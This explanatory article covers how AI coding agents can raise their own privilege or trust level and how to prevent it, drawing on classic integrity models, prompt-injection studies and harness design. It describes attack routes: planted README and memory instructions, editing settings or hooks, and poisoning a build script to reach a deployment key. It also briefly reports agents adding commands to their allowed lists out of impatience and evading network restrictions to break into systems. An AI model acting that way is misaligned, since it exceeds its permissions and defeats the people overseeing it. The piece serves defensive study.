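# Preventing AI agents from raising their own privilege or trust level

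## What it means for an agent to raise its own privilege or trust level

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, running commands, sending messages and changing settings. In computer security, privilege escalation has long meant a user or program gaining more power over a system than the system's owner granted. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a low-privilege user on a Unix machine might exploit a bug to reach another user's files (horizontal escalation) or to take full administrator control (vertical escalation). An agent can escalate without a bug. It does much of its work by writing files, and some files hold the rules that limit it or text that it will later read as instructions, so ordinary write access can be enough for it to raise its own privilege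 or trust level.

### Model, harness, tools and context

The model by itself only produces text. The harness is the program that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and enforces its permissions. A tool is an operation the harness offers, such as reading a file or running a shell command. Claude Code, the coding agent described in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, is a harness that uses Claude models for reasoning.

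*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes the cycle in which the model reads the context and proposes a tool call. The context is the transcript of the session so far, and a tool call is a tool's name with concrete arguments. The harness executes the call and appends the result to the context, which the model reads before proposing the next call. A single request can set off hundreds of these calls, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* by the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026).

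Bolin also describes what the transcript contains in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness starts it with a description of the agent's permissions, followed by any standing instructions from the developer and the user, a description of the working directory, and then the request. Each of these items has a role. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. If the model proposes to print the project's README, the harness runs the command and adds the file's contents as tool output to the same list, which then contains system text, the user's request and text written by a stranger.

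The labels affect how much weight the model gives each item, but they do not force the model to follow them. A language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from everything that came before it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, whereas a database can keep its commands strictly separate from the data they handle.

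### A coding agent and a downloaded repository

Suppose a developer downloads a software repository and asks a coding agent to set it up. The repository includes a README that nobody has vetted and a project settings file that can set which actions the harness allows without asking. The developer's company also has a build system that tests and publishes software and holds a deployment key, the secret that authorises publication. The agent runs on the developer's machine and does not have the key, but it can edit the build script that the build system will later run.

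In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) planted a flaw in a project's setup documents, then told agents to read the freshly cloned files and install everything the project needed. Across four harnesses and seven models, the agents reliably caught crude misspellings of package names, but almost all of them installed software from untrusted sources. The harness mattered as much as the model. When the researchers changed only the harness, detection of one attack fell from ten runs in ten to nine in thirty.

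Bouras and colleagues draw the line of trust by origin. The developer's request, the system prompt and the developer's private settings count as trusted. Anything that comes from the repository or from a command's output does not, and that includes configuration files in the project. Applied to the example, their line gives this picture:

| Item | Who can change it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's request and private settings | The developer | Trusted |
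| README | Any contributor to the repository | Untrusted |
| Project settings file | Any contributor to the repository | Untrusted, though the harness may take permissions from it |
| Output of the setup commands | Whoever wrote the code that runs | Untrusted |
| Deployment key | The company | A secret, outside the agent's reach |

The project settings file is the awkward case, because an untrusted source supplies it and the harness acts on it. Claude Code applies only some of its settings. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that a project's own file can start a session in a mode that accepts file edits without asking, but not in the mode that skips permission prompts or the mode where a second model replaces the developer as reviewer.

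### Two things that can rise

Privilege is what the harness and the operating system let an agent do. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness shows the developer most shell commands before running them, and one option is to approve the command and not be asked again. If the developer picks that option, the harness saves a rule that also applies to later sessions in a settings file at the root of the repository. This raises the agent's privilege, and a person entitled to raise it made the decision. If a harness let the agent write the same rule to the same file with its editing tool, the approval prompt would also disappear, but nobody would have agreed to the change.

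Text in an agent's context cannot raise the agent's privilege on its own. Anthropic states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so instructions in a prompt influence what the model attempts but not what Claude Code allows. For example, adding a line to a README that permits the agent to run any command would not change its privilege.

Trust level, unlike privilege, is how much authority a piece of text, or an agent, has to direct what happens next. A web page that an agent consults should supply information, not instructions. Its trust level rises when the agent later treats its text as the user's wishes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a case in ChatGPT's Mac app. Text in an untrusted document or website caused the app to store instructions in its Memories feature, which is supposed to hold the user's own preferences. The app then sent the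 user's later conversations to an attacker's server. This raised the untrusted text to the trust level of the user's own without changing any permissions, since the app could already contact any server.

Coding agents have similar storage. Claude Code saves notes for itself in a file as it works and loads the beginning of that file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, at the start of each session. If the agent copies a sentence from the README into its notes, the next session loads it alongside the developer's standing instructions, perhaps with no sign of where it came from.

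Text can gain authority without being stored. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), which tested agents on 500 real README files with planted instructions, reports that agents installing software treat such documents as trusted task input. A README does have some real authority, because the developer asked the agent to set up the project and that is where setup instructions normally are. The agent goes wrong when it extends that authority to steps the developer would never have wanted.

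A rise in privilege can cause a rise in trust level, and vice versa. For example, if the agent obeys a README line that tells it to edit the settings file, a rise in trust level has caused a rise in privilege.

### Two causes

One cause is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow it as an instruction. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the screening model to approve it. Security researchers call this form indirect because the applicant never touches the screening system, only a document that the system later reads.

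An instruction's wording is not enough to tell whether it is an attack. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to delete a particular file, which is routine if it comes from the user but sabotage if it comes from a stranger's document. The paper therefore defines indirect prompt injection as a case where the agent both follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and, as a result, takes an action that does not fit the user's task. A filter that looks only for suspicious phrases cannot check either condition.

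Attacks of this kind seem to be rare in the wild, at least in the form researchers have counted. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments for text that is hidden from human readers but reaches agents. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items, and another 4 in more than two million README files. This count would not include an openly visible setup instruction like the one Bagmar and Saraf planted. More than half of the attacks targeted a project's own agents for sorting issues, reviewing code or running builds, which often hold access tokens or other secrets.

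The other cause requires no attacker. Halfway through the setup, an agent finds that the harness blocks a command it needs. The README contains no malicious instructions and the developer's request is sincere, but the agent adds the command to the allowed list because that lets it finish sooner. Agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations did something comparable on a much larger scale when they got around network restrictions and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no outsider directing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accordingly says the system should block a prohibited action whether it stems from manipulation, a model's error or a misaligned objective. Locking the settings file prevents the change in either case, while a detector of injected text does not help when there is no attacker.

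### Integrity and the reference monitor

Security engineers separate confidentiality, which concerns who may learn something, from integrity, which concerns who may change or direct it. A leaked deployment key is a failure of confidentiality, while README text that ends up controlling the settings file is a failure of integrity, even if no secret leaves the machine. In the ChatGPT case, integrity failed first, when a stranger's text corrupted the memory, and confidentiality failed when the corrupted memory caused the conversations to leak. Protecting either integrity or confidentiality does not guarantee the other. CapScope, a system built by Bouras and colleagues, checks each tool call against permissions the model cannot alter, but they say it does not protect confidentiality, because a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data.

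Integrity models assign ranks to subjects, such as agents, and to the objects they act on, such as files, prompts and settings. The best-known rule, from Kenneth Biba, forbids a subject from changing an object more trusted than itself, which is called writing up. The objects that matter most for agents are control files, meaning any file, prompt or setting whose content changes what an agent may do or whom it obeys. Examples include the project settings file and the agent's saved notes. A README also works as a control file whenever an agent obeys it, even though it should only be documentation.

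A rule also needs something to enforce it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a report to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The threat was that a legitimate user might write a program to modify the operating system and switch off its controls. The study recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a subject to use an object against a list of what that subject may do. If the list is laid out as a grid, with a row for each subject and a column for each object, each cell holds the permitted operations. For a coding agent, the cell to worry about is the one for the file that stores the grid, because permission to write to that file would let the agent change its own permissions.

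One of the panel's three requirements was that the monitor be tamper-proof, since a check is useless if its subjects can alter it. An agent that edits the permission file has tampered with the monitor, even if it never touches the harness's code.

The monitor must also check every access. Anderson reasoned that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. Codex, as Bolin described it in January 2026, confined only its own shell tool to a sandbox and left tools from outside servers to enforce their own limits. By Anderson's logic, each of those servers was part of the security apparatus. Bouras and colleagues note that a hook that only observes tool calls is inadequate, because the harness must be able to refuse a call before it runs.

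Finally, the monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, or nobody has grounds for calling the system secure. Anderson's counterexample was a Honeywell operating system with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check. A language model fails this requirement too. In recent versions of Claude Code, most interactive sessions start by default in auto mode, where a second model reviews most actions in the developer's place. Anthropic says that this mode reduces prompts but does not guarantee safety. The second model may well stop many bad calls, but no one can write down exactly which actions it will allow, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to model-based monitors for this reason. Claude Code's fixed deny rules, which apply in every mode, come closer to meeting Anderson's requirement.

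### Escalation as any unnecessary action

Ji and colleagues offer a formal definition of escalation for agents, and it measures actions by need. They treat a session as a series of states. In each state *S*ᵢ, an agent may generate actions, and an action is either a tool call with its arguments or a message to another agent. For a user's request *q*, they posit a set *T*_q, the minimal set of actions required to fulfil it. An agent *a* escalates its privilege in state *S*ᵢ if it generates an action τ such that

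τ ∉ *T*_q.

An action includes its arguments, so installing the right package from the right source falls inside *T*_q, but installing it from the wrong source falls outside.

This broad definition covers attacks that a definition limited to exceeded permissions would miss. In one test, a homeowner asked an agent to let a relative into the house, using an ID from a recent message. Text planted in the message substituted another person's ID, and the agent admitted a stranger. It had called the correct tools in the correct order, and it had permission to use each of them.

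The definition is too broad for deciding whether an agent has raised its own level. It counts an agent as escalating if it runs the project's tests twice or opens a licence file it didn't need to read, even though neither action changes the agent's permissions or the authority of any text. The definition also judges each action against the request that prompted it and gives no extra weight to lasting effects. It therefore treats an unnecessary line in the settings file like an unnecessary test run, although the line will still be there next month, when the developer asks for something else. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to. The formula doesn't depend on this assumption, but their defence doesn't address agents that escalate out of impatience.

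The definition also presupposes a perfect judge who knows *T*_q, which Ji and colleagues call "oracle-defined and often not known in advance". A phone app has a more or less fixed purpose, so its maker can declare the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. But an agent receives its task in ordinary language and learns what the task involves along the way. The developer in the example could hardly list the necessary commands beforehand, since finding them is a good part of the job.

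A system can guess *T*_q. CapScope has a model predict the necessary files and commands from the developer's request and the names of the project's files, before the agent has read any of their contents. The harness then freezes the prediction so that text the agent reads later cannot widen it. Bouras and colleagues concede that the prediction may be too broad or too narrow. A narrow one would block a database that the project requires, while a broad one might cover the whole repository, including settings files. Even without knowing *T*_q, a harness can check whether a proposed write would change a control file, provided that someone has identified the control files. This is a much narrower question than whether the user's request requires the write.

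## Choosing an integrity rule: Biba's model and its alternatives

A harness that guards its control files needs a rule for deciding which writes to refuse. In the 1970s, computer scientists developed several such rules for shared military computers, where one user's program could corrupt code or data that another user relied on. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, defined three of them: the strict integrity policy, the low-water mark policy and the ring policy.

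"Biba's model" usually means the strict policy, but writers on agents don't always distinguish the three policies. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes recent defences for agents as applications of Biba's model. In its version, a subject may not read less trusted data "without being lowered to that level". The ban on reading comes from the strict policy, and the lowering from the low-water mark. The difference is large for a coding agent, because it never sees the README under the strict policy, whereas under the low-water mark it reads the README and loses some of its power to write.

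### Biba's three policies

Biba distinguished direct sabotage, such as writing to a protected file, from indirect sabotage, in which the victim uses data or code that a malicious program has prepared. He compared the first to an attack with a knife and the second to an attack with poisoned food. A README with planted instructions is a form of indirect sabotage.

Each subject or object *x* has an integrity level *i*(*x*). An object's level reflects how much damage someone could do by sabotaging it. A subject's level depends on how much the organisation trusts its user and on what the task requires. A subject can observe or modify objects, and it can invoke other subjects, which means asking them to act. Running a program file counts as observing it, because the subject takes instructions from the file.

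Under the strict policy:

- *s* may observe *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*);
- *s* may modify *o* only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*);
- *s*₁ may invoke *s*₂ only if *i*(*s*₂) ≤ *i*(*s*₁).

In Biba's model, a subject can read only from its own integrity level or above and write only to its own level or below. The invocation rule bars a subject from calling one at a higher level, so an untrusted program can't get a more trusted one to cause damage on its behalf.

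Biba proved that these rules hold over any number of steps. Suppose information travels from object *o*₁ to object *o*ₙ₊₁ through a chain of subjects, each of which reads one object and then modifies the next. At every step *k*, the reading and writing rules together give

*i*(*o*ₖ₊₁) ≤ *i*(*s*ₖ) ≤ *i*(*o*ₖ).

The integrity level of data can't rise as the data passes through agents and files, so text from a README can't reach a more trusted settings file, however many steps lie between them.

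The low-water mark policy removes the restriction on reading and lowers the reader instead. After *s* observes *o*, its new level is

*i*′(*s*) = min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*)).

The writing and invocation rules don't change, but they now apply to the subject's new level. A subject that has read ten files has the level of the least trusted file, or its own starting level if that was lower. The proof about chains still works because, by the time a subject writes, its level is no higher than that of anything it has read.

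The ring policy is named after a protection mechanism in the hardware of Multics, the operating system that the Air Force project was trying to secure. Levels are fixed and a subject may read anything, but the writing and invocation rules still apply. The proof about chains fails under this policy, since a subject can read data at the lowest level and copy it into a file at its own level. Biba left it to each program to check what it read.

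All three policies assume that someone has already established that the programs behave properly, and they protect that behaviour only from outside interference. Biba left faults inside a program to formal verification, which no one can yet do for a large language model. An agent's level can record whose authority the agent acts with, but it is no evidence that the agent will behave well.

### The coding agent under each policy

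Take the developer's coding agent again, with four levels. Web pages are at level 0. The workspace, which includes the README, the source code and the build script, is at level 1. The developer's request, standing instructions and the agent's saved notes are at level 2, and the permission settings are at level 3. The agent starts at level 2 because it acts for the developer. It then attempts these steps in order:

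| Step | Strict | Low-water mark | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the README (1) | No | Yes, and the agent falls to 1 | Yes, and the agent stays at 2 |
| Write code (1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read a web page (0) | No | Yes, and the agent falls to 0 | Yes, and the agent stays at 2 |
| Write code again (1) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Add to the saved notes (2) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Change the settings (3) | No | No | No |

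Under the strict policy, the agent can't read the README or even the code it is supposed to change. If the harness started it at level 1 instead, it could read the README, the code and the developer's request, and write code, but it couldn't consult the web or update its notes. *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, from Stony Brook University's Secure Systems Lab, criticizes strict integrity in general because someone has to choose the right level before the work begins. A developer who asks the agent to set up a project can't know whether the installation will fail with an error that only a web search explains.

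With the low-water mark, the agent may look up the error but can't then apply the fix, because the code is at level 1 and reading the page has lowered the agent to level 0. Closing the page doesn't restore the agent's level, because the text is still in its context. The order of work also matters, since the agent could have written the code before reading the page. MITRE's report calls this "rather disagreeable behavior". A program could accidentally cut itself off from files it needed, and the only remedy was to restart it. For an agent, that means starting a new session without the web page.

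The low-water mark keeps README text out of the agent's saved notes. Once the agent has read the README, it is at level 1 and can't write to notes at level 2.

Under the ring policy, the developer would hardly notice any restriction, and the settings file would still be safe from a direct write. But text from the web page can enter the code and the notes, and the next session will treat those notes as level 2. The text's trust level has then risen without anyone writing to a higher level. Biba's answer was that the program should validate what it reads. An ordinary program sometimes can, for example by rejecting anything that isn't a date. A language model can't reliably do the same with free text, so the ring policy leaves checking to the component least able to do it.

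Handing the web search to a helper agent at level 0 doesn't solve this by itself. The main agent may invoke the helper, but the helper may not invoke the main agent, and Biba treated returning an answer as invoking the caller. Calls that return an answer therefore work only between subjects at the same level. The helper could leave its findings in a level-0 file, but reading them would lower the main agent to level 0 under the low-water mark policy, and the strict policy would forbid the main agent from reading them.

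Assigning the levels is also harder than the table suggests. A project settings file belongs at level 3 if the harness ranks it by the damage it could do, but a downloaded copy came from strangers and should get level 1 at most. Giving it level 3 on arrival would amount to letting the download write up. The harness can ignore the permissions in the file or have the developer install them deliberately. The developer's request should get level 2 only if the developer hasn't pasted in someone else's text.

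The file's location is also a problem. Biba required a directory to rank at least as high as anything inside it, because someone who can rename a directory can put another in its place, making a trusted path lead to the wrong file. A level-3 settings file inside a level-1 workspace breaks this rule, so an agent could replace the folder that holds the file without changing the file itself.

### Denning's lattice

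Biba's levels can form a single ladder, but they don't have to. A year before his report, Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), had given a more general account of how labels should combine. Her model consists of storage objects, processes, a set of security classes, an operator ⊕ that combines two classes, and a relation → between classes. *A* → *B* means that information in class *A* may flow into class *B*. If a program computes a value from *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and stores it in *b*, the flow is secure only if

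*A*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *A*ₙ → *B*,

where each capital letter is the class of the corresponding object.

Denning argued that the classes in any consistent system form a lattice, a partially ordered set in which any two members have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. For instance, the flow relation → must be transitive, because if a value may move from *A* to *B* and then from *B* to *C*, a rule against moving it directly from *A* to *C* would achieve nothing.

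Her examples concern secrecy, where information may flow only towards more secret classes. For integrity, the permitted direction is from more trusted to less trusted, so when levels are ranked in a single order, ⊕ picks the lower one. If an agent writes a summary from the developer's request (2), some source code (1) and a web page (0), the summary is at level 0.

Labeling each piece of text with the set of outside parties who have influenced it makes it possible to separate parties that a ladder would rank equally. Text derived from two packages carries both authors' names, and a file can accept it only if the developer has cleared that file for both authors. A ladder would put both packages at level 1 and let either author's text into the other's files. Biba's report has a similar device, compartments, which divides information by subject area as well as by rank.

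Denning also showed why tracking copied text isn't enough. If *b* starts out nonzero and a program sets it to 0 only when *a* is 0, anyone who looks at *b* afterwards can tell whether *a* was 0, even if the program never carried out the assignment. Denning called this an implicit flow. An agent produces one when it disables a test because of something it read in a README, even if the edit contains none of the README's words.

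A system can contain these flows in an ordinary program. Denning described a design by J. S. Fenton in which the program's current position has its own class. When the program enters a conditional block, the machine combines that class with the class of the condition, then restores the old class when the program leaves. A language model has no comparable point of exit, because anything in its context may affect every later token. Unless the harness has information that justifies a different level, it is safe to assume that each output has the level of the least trusted item in the context, which is the low-water mark rule.

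MITRE's report considers a version in which the labels of files can fall as well as those of subjects. It notes that because labels never rise, careless behaviour would eventually lower them all to the lowest level in use, a process now known as label creep. This version would make bad modifications visible but wouldn't prevent them.

### Certified procedures instead of levels

David Clark and David Wilson took a different approach in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), starting from the way businesses protect their accounts. Besides deciding whether a clerk is trustworthy enough to touch the ledger, a company makes the clerk use a set procedure, such as double-entry bookkeeping, and has different people order goods, receive them and pay for them.

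In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change protected data only by running transformation procedures certified to take the data from one valid state to another. Separate verification procedures confirm that the data are valid. The system stores permissions as triples that name a user, a procedure and the data on which that user may run it. A procedure that accepts unprotected input must either turn it into valid data or reject it. To separate duties, the model requires different people to perform the steps of a sensitive transaction and bars whoever certifies a procedure from running it.

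For the coding agent, this would mean blocking its editing tool and shell from accessing the settings file and providing one procedure for adding a permission rule. The procedure would check the rule's form, show the developer exactly what it allows, and log the change. The agent could propose a rule, but only the developer could approve it. Biba's policies can stop the agent from changing the settings, but they don't define a proper change, as this procedure does.

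Certification is the difficult part of Clark and Wilson's model, because someone has to examine each procedure and decide that it does only what it should. This is feasible for a short program that adds one line to a file, but not for "edit this codebase as the developer would want". A language model can't serve as a certified procedure for the same reason that it can't serve as a reference monitor. Four years after Clark and Wilson's paper, Ivan (1991) compared their model with Biba's in a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School and observed that data security had an accepted standard but integrity still had none.

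### Deciding whether a right can leak

An organisation could also skip general rules and write its own list of permissions, with commands for changing them, but it is hard to work out which permissions those commands could eventually grant. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies this problem for systems built on an access matrix, the grid of permissions that a reference monitor consults. Commands in the paper's model can check for certain rights and then add or delete rights, or create and destroy subjects and objects. Its safety question is whether a given subject can ever acquire a given right to a given object.

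They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every such system. Because commands can keep creating objects and rights, a matrix can simulate a general-purpose computer, with a right leaking exactly when the computer halts. A procedure that could always tell whether a right can leak would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The result doesn't make any particular system unsafe, or even impossible to analyse, and restricted kinds of system do allow an answer:

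- If no command can create anything, the matrix has a finite number of states, and a program could in principle check them all.
- If each command performs only one elementary operation, the question is also decidable. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in one of the original proofs about this case, which had assumed that deleting rights could never matter.
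- Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system, also in 1976, in which the time needed to decide the question grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*.

A harness that lets agents start other agents, create files and write permission rules has the features of the hard case. Both Denning and Biba cited the 1976 result as a reason to prefer something simpler. Under fixed levels, the writing rule forbids an agent at level 2 from modifying a file at level 3 in every state, so nobody needs to search possible future states to check whether it could. This holds only if the agent can't change the levels, so the harness must protect the record of levels at least as well as the settings.

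### LOMAC and the low-water mark in use

Biba recommended against the low-water mark, but it proved the easiest policy to add to an existing operating system. *LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) described a module for standard Linux systems that used two integrity levels. System programs, libraries and configuration files were high, while ordinary users' files and the network were low. Any process that read something low, even one with administrator rights, became low permanently and could no longer change high files or send signals to high processes.

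Fraser (2000) explained the choice in a message to a FreeBSD mailing list, saying that compatibility came first and quality of protection second. By that standard LOMAC did fairly well. It needed no site-specific configuration, and compiling the Linux kernel took 3.1 per cent longer with it, although some narrower benchmarks slowed by as much as 16 per cent. Fraser did no formal usability study. As evidence, he reported that he had reinstalled the module on his chief scientist's workstation and forgotten to mention it, and that the chief scientist didn't notice for 11 days, though the machine had seen only light use.

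Some programs couldn't work under the rule. The program that obtains a machine's network settings has to read from the network and then write to a system file, which is what LOMAC was designed to prevent. The system log and remote administration had similar problems. Fraser dealt with these by keeping a short list of trusted programs whose integrity level never dropped. He acknowledged that LOMAC would not restrict an attacker who took over one of them. One program on the list let an administrator copy a downloaded file into the high-integrity area and logged the copy, which is close to what Clark and Wilson had in mind.

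Other gaps came from the implementation. Programs could get around LOMAC by changing a file through memory instead of the usual write operation, so LOMAC failed the reference monitor's requirement to check every access. Temporary files were always at the low level, so administrators couldn't run a standard compiler at the high level.

For agents, the most useful part of this history may be the third level that Fraser tried and dropped. Early versions of LOMAC could put most of a user's files at a middle level, above anything from the outside network. Users then had to run separate text editors for middle and low files and remember which one to use. Dropping the middle level removed that nuisance, but it also removed any protection for the user's own work. On a LOMAC machine, a coding agent that had read a web page could rewrite the developer's source code, since the page and the code were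 both low. Much of LOMAC's ease of use came from leaving out the protection that the four-level example tries to provide.

Later systems tried to make the drop in level less disruptive. Stony Brook University Secure Systems Lab worked on self-revocation, in which a process loses access to a file it is already using because it has just read a less trusted one. Most programs aren't designed to handle a write that fails halfway through. The lab's version blocks a process from opening the less trusted file if doing so would cause such a failure later. FreeBSD's manual page *mac_lomac(4)* describes another adjustment, which lets a program start at a lower effective level and keep the ability to rise again.

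An agent might handle an early refusal better than a conventional program would, because it can read the error message and change its plan. But it might also look for a way around the refusal, so the harness has to enforce the rule on every way of accessing the file.

### The low-water mark applied to agents

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, a system that applies the low-water mark to agents. An ELBA agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, where a program's type specifies what kinds of outside effect it can have. ELBA checks the type before running a program and rejects any program that tries to write to a file directly instead of through the approved operations.

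The approved operations use an existing Haskell library, LIO, that keeps a current label for each computation. When the computation reads a web page, its integrity falls to the page's level. If it then tries to write somewhere more trusted, LIO stops it with an error.

ELBA's agents read outside data by starting a helper, which is a fresh call to the model with its own task. This partly solves the restart problem that put Biba off. If the harness isolates the helper, only the helper's level drops. Its answer comes back in a sealed, labelled form, which the main agent can pass to a tool without reading. The tool accepts or rejects the contents based on the label. In the coding example, a helper could read the web page and draft a fix while the main agent stayed at level 2. The tool that writes code would still reject the draft, because the draft would be labelled 0 and the code is at level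 1. Someone would have to accept the draft deliberately, which is called endorsement.

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA with four models on the Slack tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. It has 21 user tasks and 5 attacks there, which make 105 combinations. The models resisted all 105 attacks even with the policy switched off, which left the policy nothing to prove. The researchers therefore simulated the worst case: whenever a helper received planted text, they replaced its whole task with that text, so that it simply followed the attacker. Over seven rounds, or 735 runs for each model, the results were:

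| Model | Attacks resisted without policy | Attacks resisted with policy | Tasks completed without policy | Tasks completed with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The benchmark had marked 29 runs as successful attacks, but the researchers reviewed each one and found that the agent had only opened a harmless web address. The perfect score against attacks doesn't count these runs as successes. The score mostly follows from the rule, which blocks forbidden flows whatever the model does, but covers only the flows that the policy forbids.

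The experiment's main finding is that the policy made the agents finish fewer tasks. Under attack, they finished between 40 and 48 per cent of their tasks with the policy on, compared with 67 to 76 per cent without it. With no attacker present, they finished 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks with the policy on, compared with 14 to 18 without it. CaMeL, an earlier system in which the model writes its whole program before it sees any untrusted data, finished only 4 to 6 of the 21 with its own policies on, though ELBA took about three times as long to run.

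These were office tasks in a simulated chat workspace, so the figures don't transfer directly to coding. A coding agent that constantly moves between documentation and source files could well lose more. ELBA also requires developers to write the harness in Haskell, or in another language with the same properties, because its guarantee depends on every part of the system passing the type check.

### What speaks for each rule

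MITRE's report recommends the strict policy because it gives the strongest practicable protection and is the easiest to understand and verify. The policy best suits agents whose inputs are few and known in advance. An agent that publishes releases could run at a high level and read only reviewed code and the developer's request. It would never need the README, and no stranger's text could influence it. The same policy would make a general coding agent nearly useless, unless the harness ran it at a low level, where it could write hardly anything of value.

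The low-water mark suits agents that can't tell beforehand what they will have to read. It keeps the strict policy's guarantee about chains but restricts the agent only once it reads something untrusted. Helpers reduce the disruption further, because a harness can start and discard them far more easily than a 1970s system could restart a user's program. However, ELBA lost more than a third of the tasks completed under attack, and experience with LOMAC indicates that a usable system soon needs exceptions.

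Biba offered the ring policy as a fallback for places where the strict policy was too cumbersome. Its main advantage is that a harness can adopt it today without tracking what the agent has read. It would stop an agent from adding a command to its own allowed list, but it does nothing about a web page that becomes a saved note or a poisoned build script that a more trusted build system later runs.

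All three policies forbid writing up, so a developer can lock the settings first and choose a rule for reading later. Clark and Wilson's approach can be added to any of them for the few files that should change only by a known procedure and with a person's consent.

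## Putting an agent's settings out of its own reach

An integrity rule protects only the files that someone has ranked as trusted. In the running example, the permission settings are at level 3, but many other files also control what the agent, the developer's shell or the company's build system does. Anyone who wants to lock an agent's settings has to list those files first.

### The control files of a coding agent

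In the entries below, a tool server is a separate program that gives the agent extra tools, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A start-up hook is a command that the harness runs automatically when a session begins. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the model loads when a task seems to need it. A subagent is a helper agent with its own instructions.

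| Control file | Who reads it later | With what authority |
|---|---|---|
| Approval settings | The harness | Decides which tool calls run without a prompt |
| Tool-server configuration | The harness, when it starts the servers | Runs commands as the developer |
| Start-up hooks | The harness, when a session begins | Run commands as the developer |
| Instruction files | The model, in every session | Direct the agent alongside the developer's requests |
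| Skills | The model, when a task seems to need one | Direct the agent and can run scripts as the developer |
| Subagent definitions | The harness, when it starts a helper | Set the helper's instructions and tools |
| Build scripts | The developer's shell or the build system | The developer's rights, or the build system's |
| Shell profiles | The shell, whenever a terminal opens | Everything the developer can do |

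A file does nothing until something acts on it, so the second and third columns matter more than what the file looks like. Tool-server configuration looks like plain data, but it includes the command that starts each server, so anyone who can edit it can choose a program to run. Skills combine the two kinds of authority. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a skill's text directs the model while its scripts can run with the user's own rights, and cites a scan of 42,447 skills in which 26.1 per cent had at least one vulnerability.

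A real inventory is much longer than eight rows. Anthropic lists about a dozen directories and more than thirty files that Claude Code treats specially, including settings for Git, shells, package managers, build tools and code editors.

### Whatever can change a control file is one too

Suppose the harness locks the settings file but leaves a start-up hook writable. The agent can't edit the settings directly, but it can write a hook that edits them when the next session starts. The hook should therefore be locked too, as should any file that can change the hook.

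Write *x* → *y* if whoever controls *x* can change *y*. Begin with a set *C*₀ of obvious control files and keep adding:

*C*ₙ₊₁ = *C*ₙ ∪ {*x* : *x* → *y* for some *y* in *C*ₙ}.

When a round adds nothing new, the list is closed under writing. The process always ends if the files and permissions are fixed, although Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved the general problem undecidable. The list should also include paths where no file exists yet, because an agent can create a settings file there.

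Some of Claude Code's entries seem to come from this kind of reasoning. If the settings file is a symbolic link (a pointer to another file), Claude Code protects the file it points to. It also protects any settings file the developer named on the command line, and any folder of plug-in code that it reloads when a file changes.

Taken literally, though, the procedure soon classifies the whole project as control files. When a developer runs the tests on a laptop, the test code has the developer's rights and could rewrite the approval settings, so every test file and every source file the tests load is a control file. An agent that can't write to any of them is useless for coding. This resembles label creep, except that here the trusted label is the one that spreads.

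For each arrow, the developer can either stop the agent from writing the file or restrict whatever runs it. For example, if the tests run in a sandbox that can't write to the settings, there is no longer an arrow from the source code to the settings, and the source code comes off the list.

### Two steps to the deployment key

In the running example, the agent has no access to the deployment key, but the build system does:

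agent → build script → build system → deployment key

The agent first edits the build script, which is an ordinary workspace file at level 1. When the build system later runs the script, the script has access to the key and can use it or send it elsewhere. Every permission check passes, because the agent may edit the script and the build system may use the key. The agent can therefore publish, even though the company never gave it the right to.

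The same calculation works for any subject. Let *A*(*x*) be everything that *x* can bring about. If *x* can write a file *f* and *y* runs *f*, then

*A*(*y*) ⊆ *A*(*x*).

Here *x* is the agent, *y* is the build system, and *A*(*y*) includes publishing a release. Biba's strict policy would break the chain at the second step by forbidding a level-3 build system from running a level-1 script. The low-water mark policy would let the build system run the script but lower the system to level 1, where it could no longer publish.

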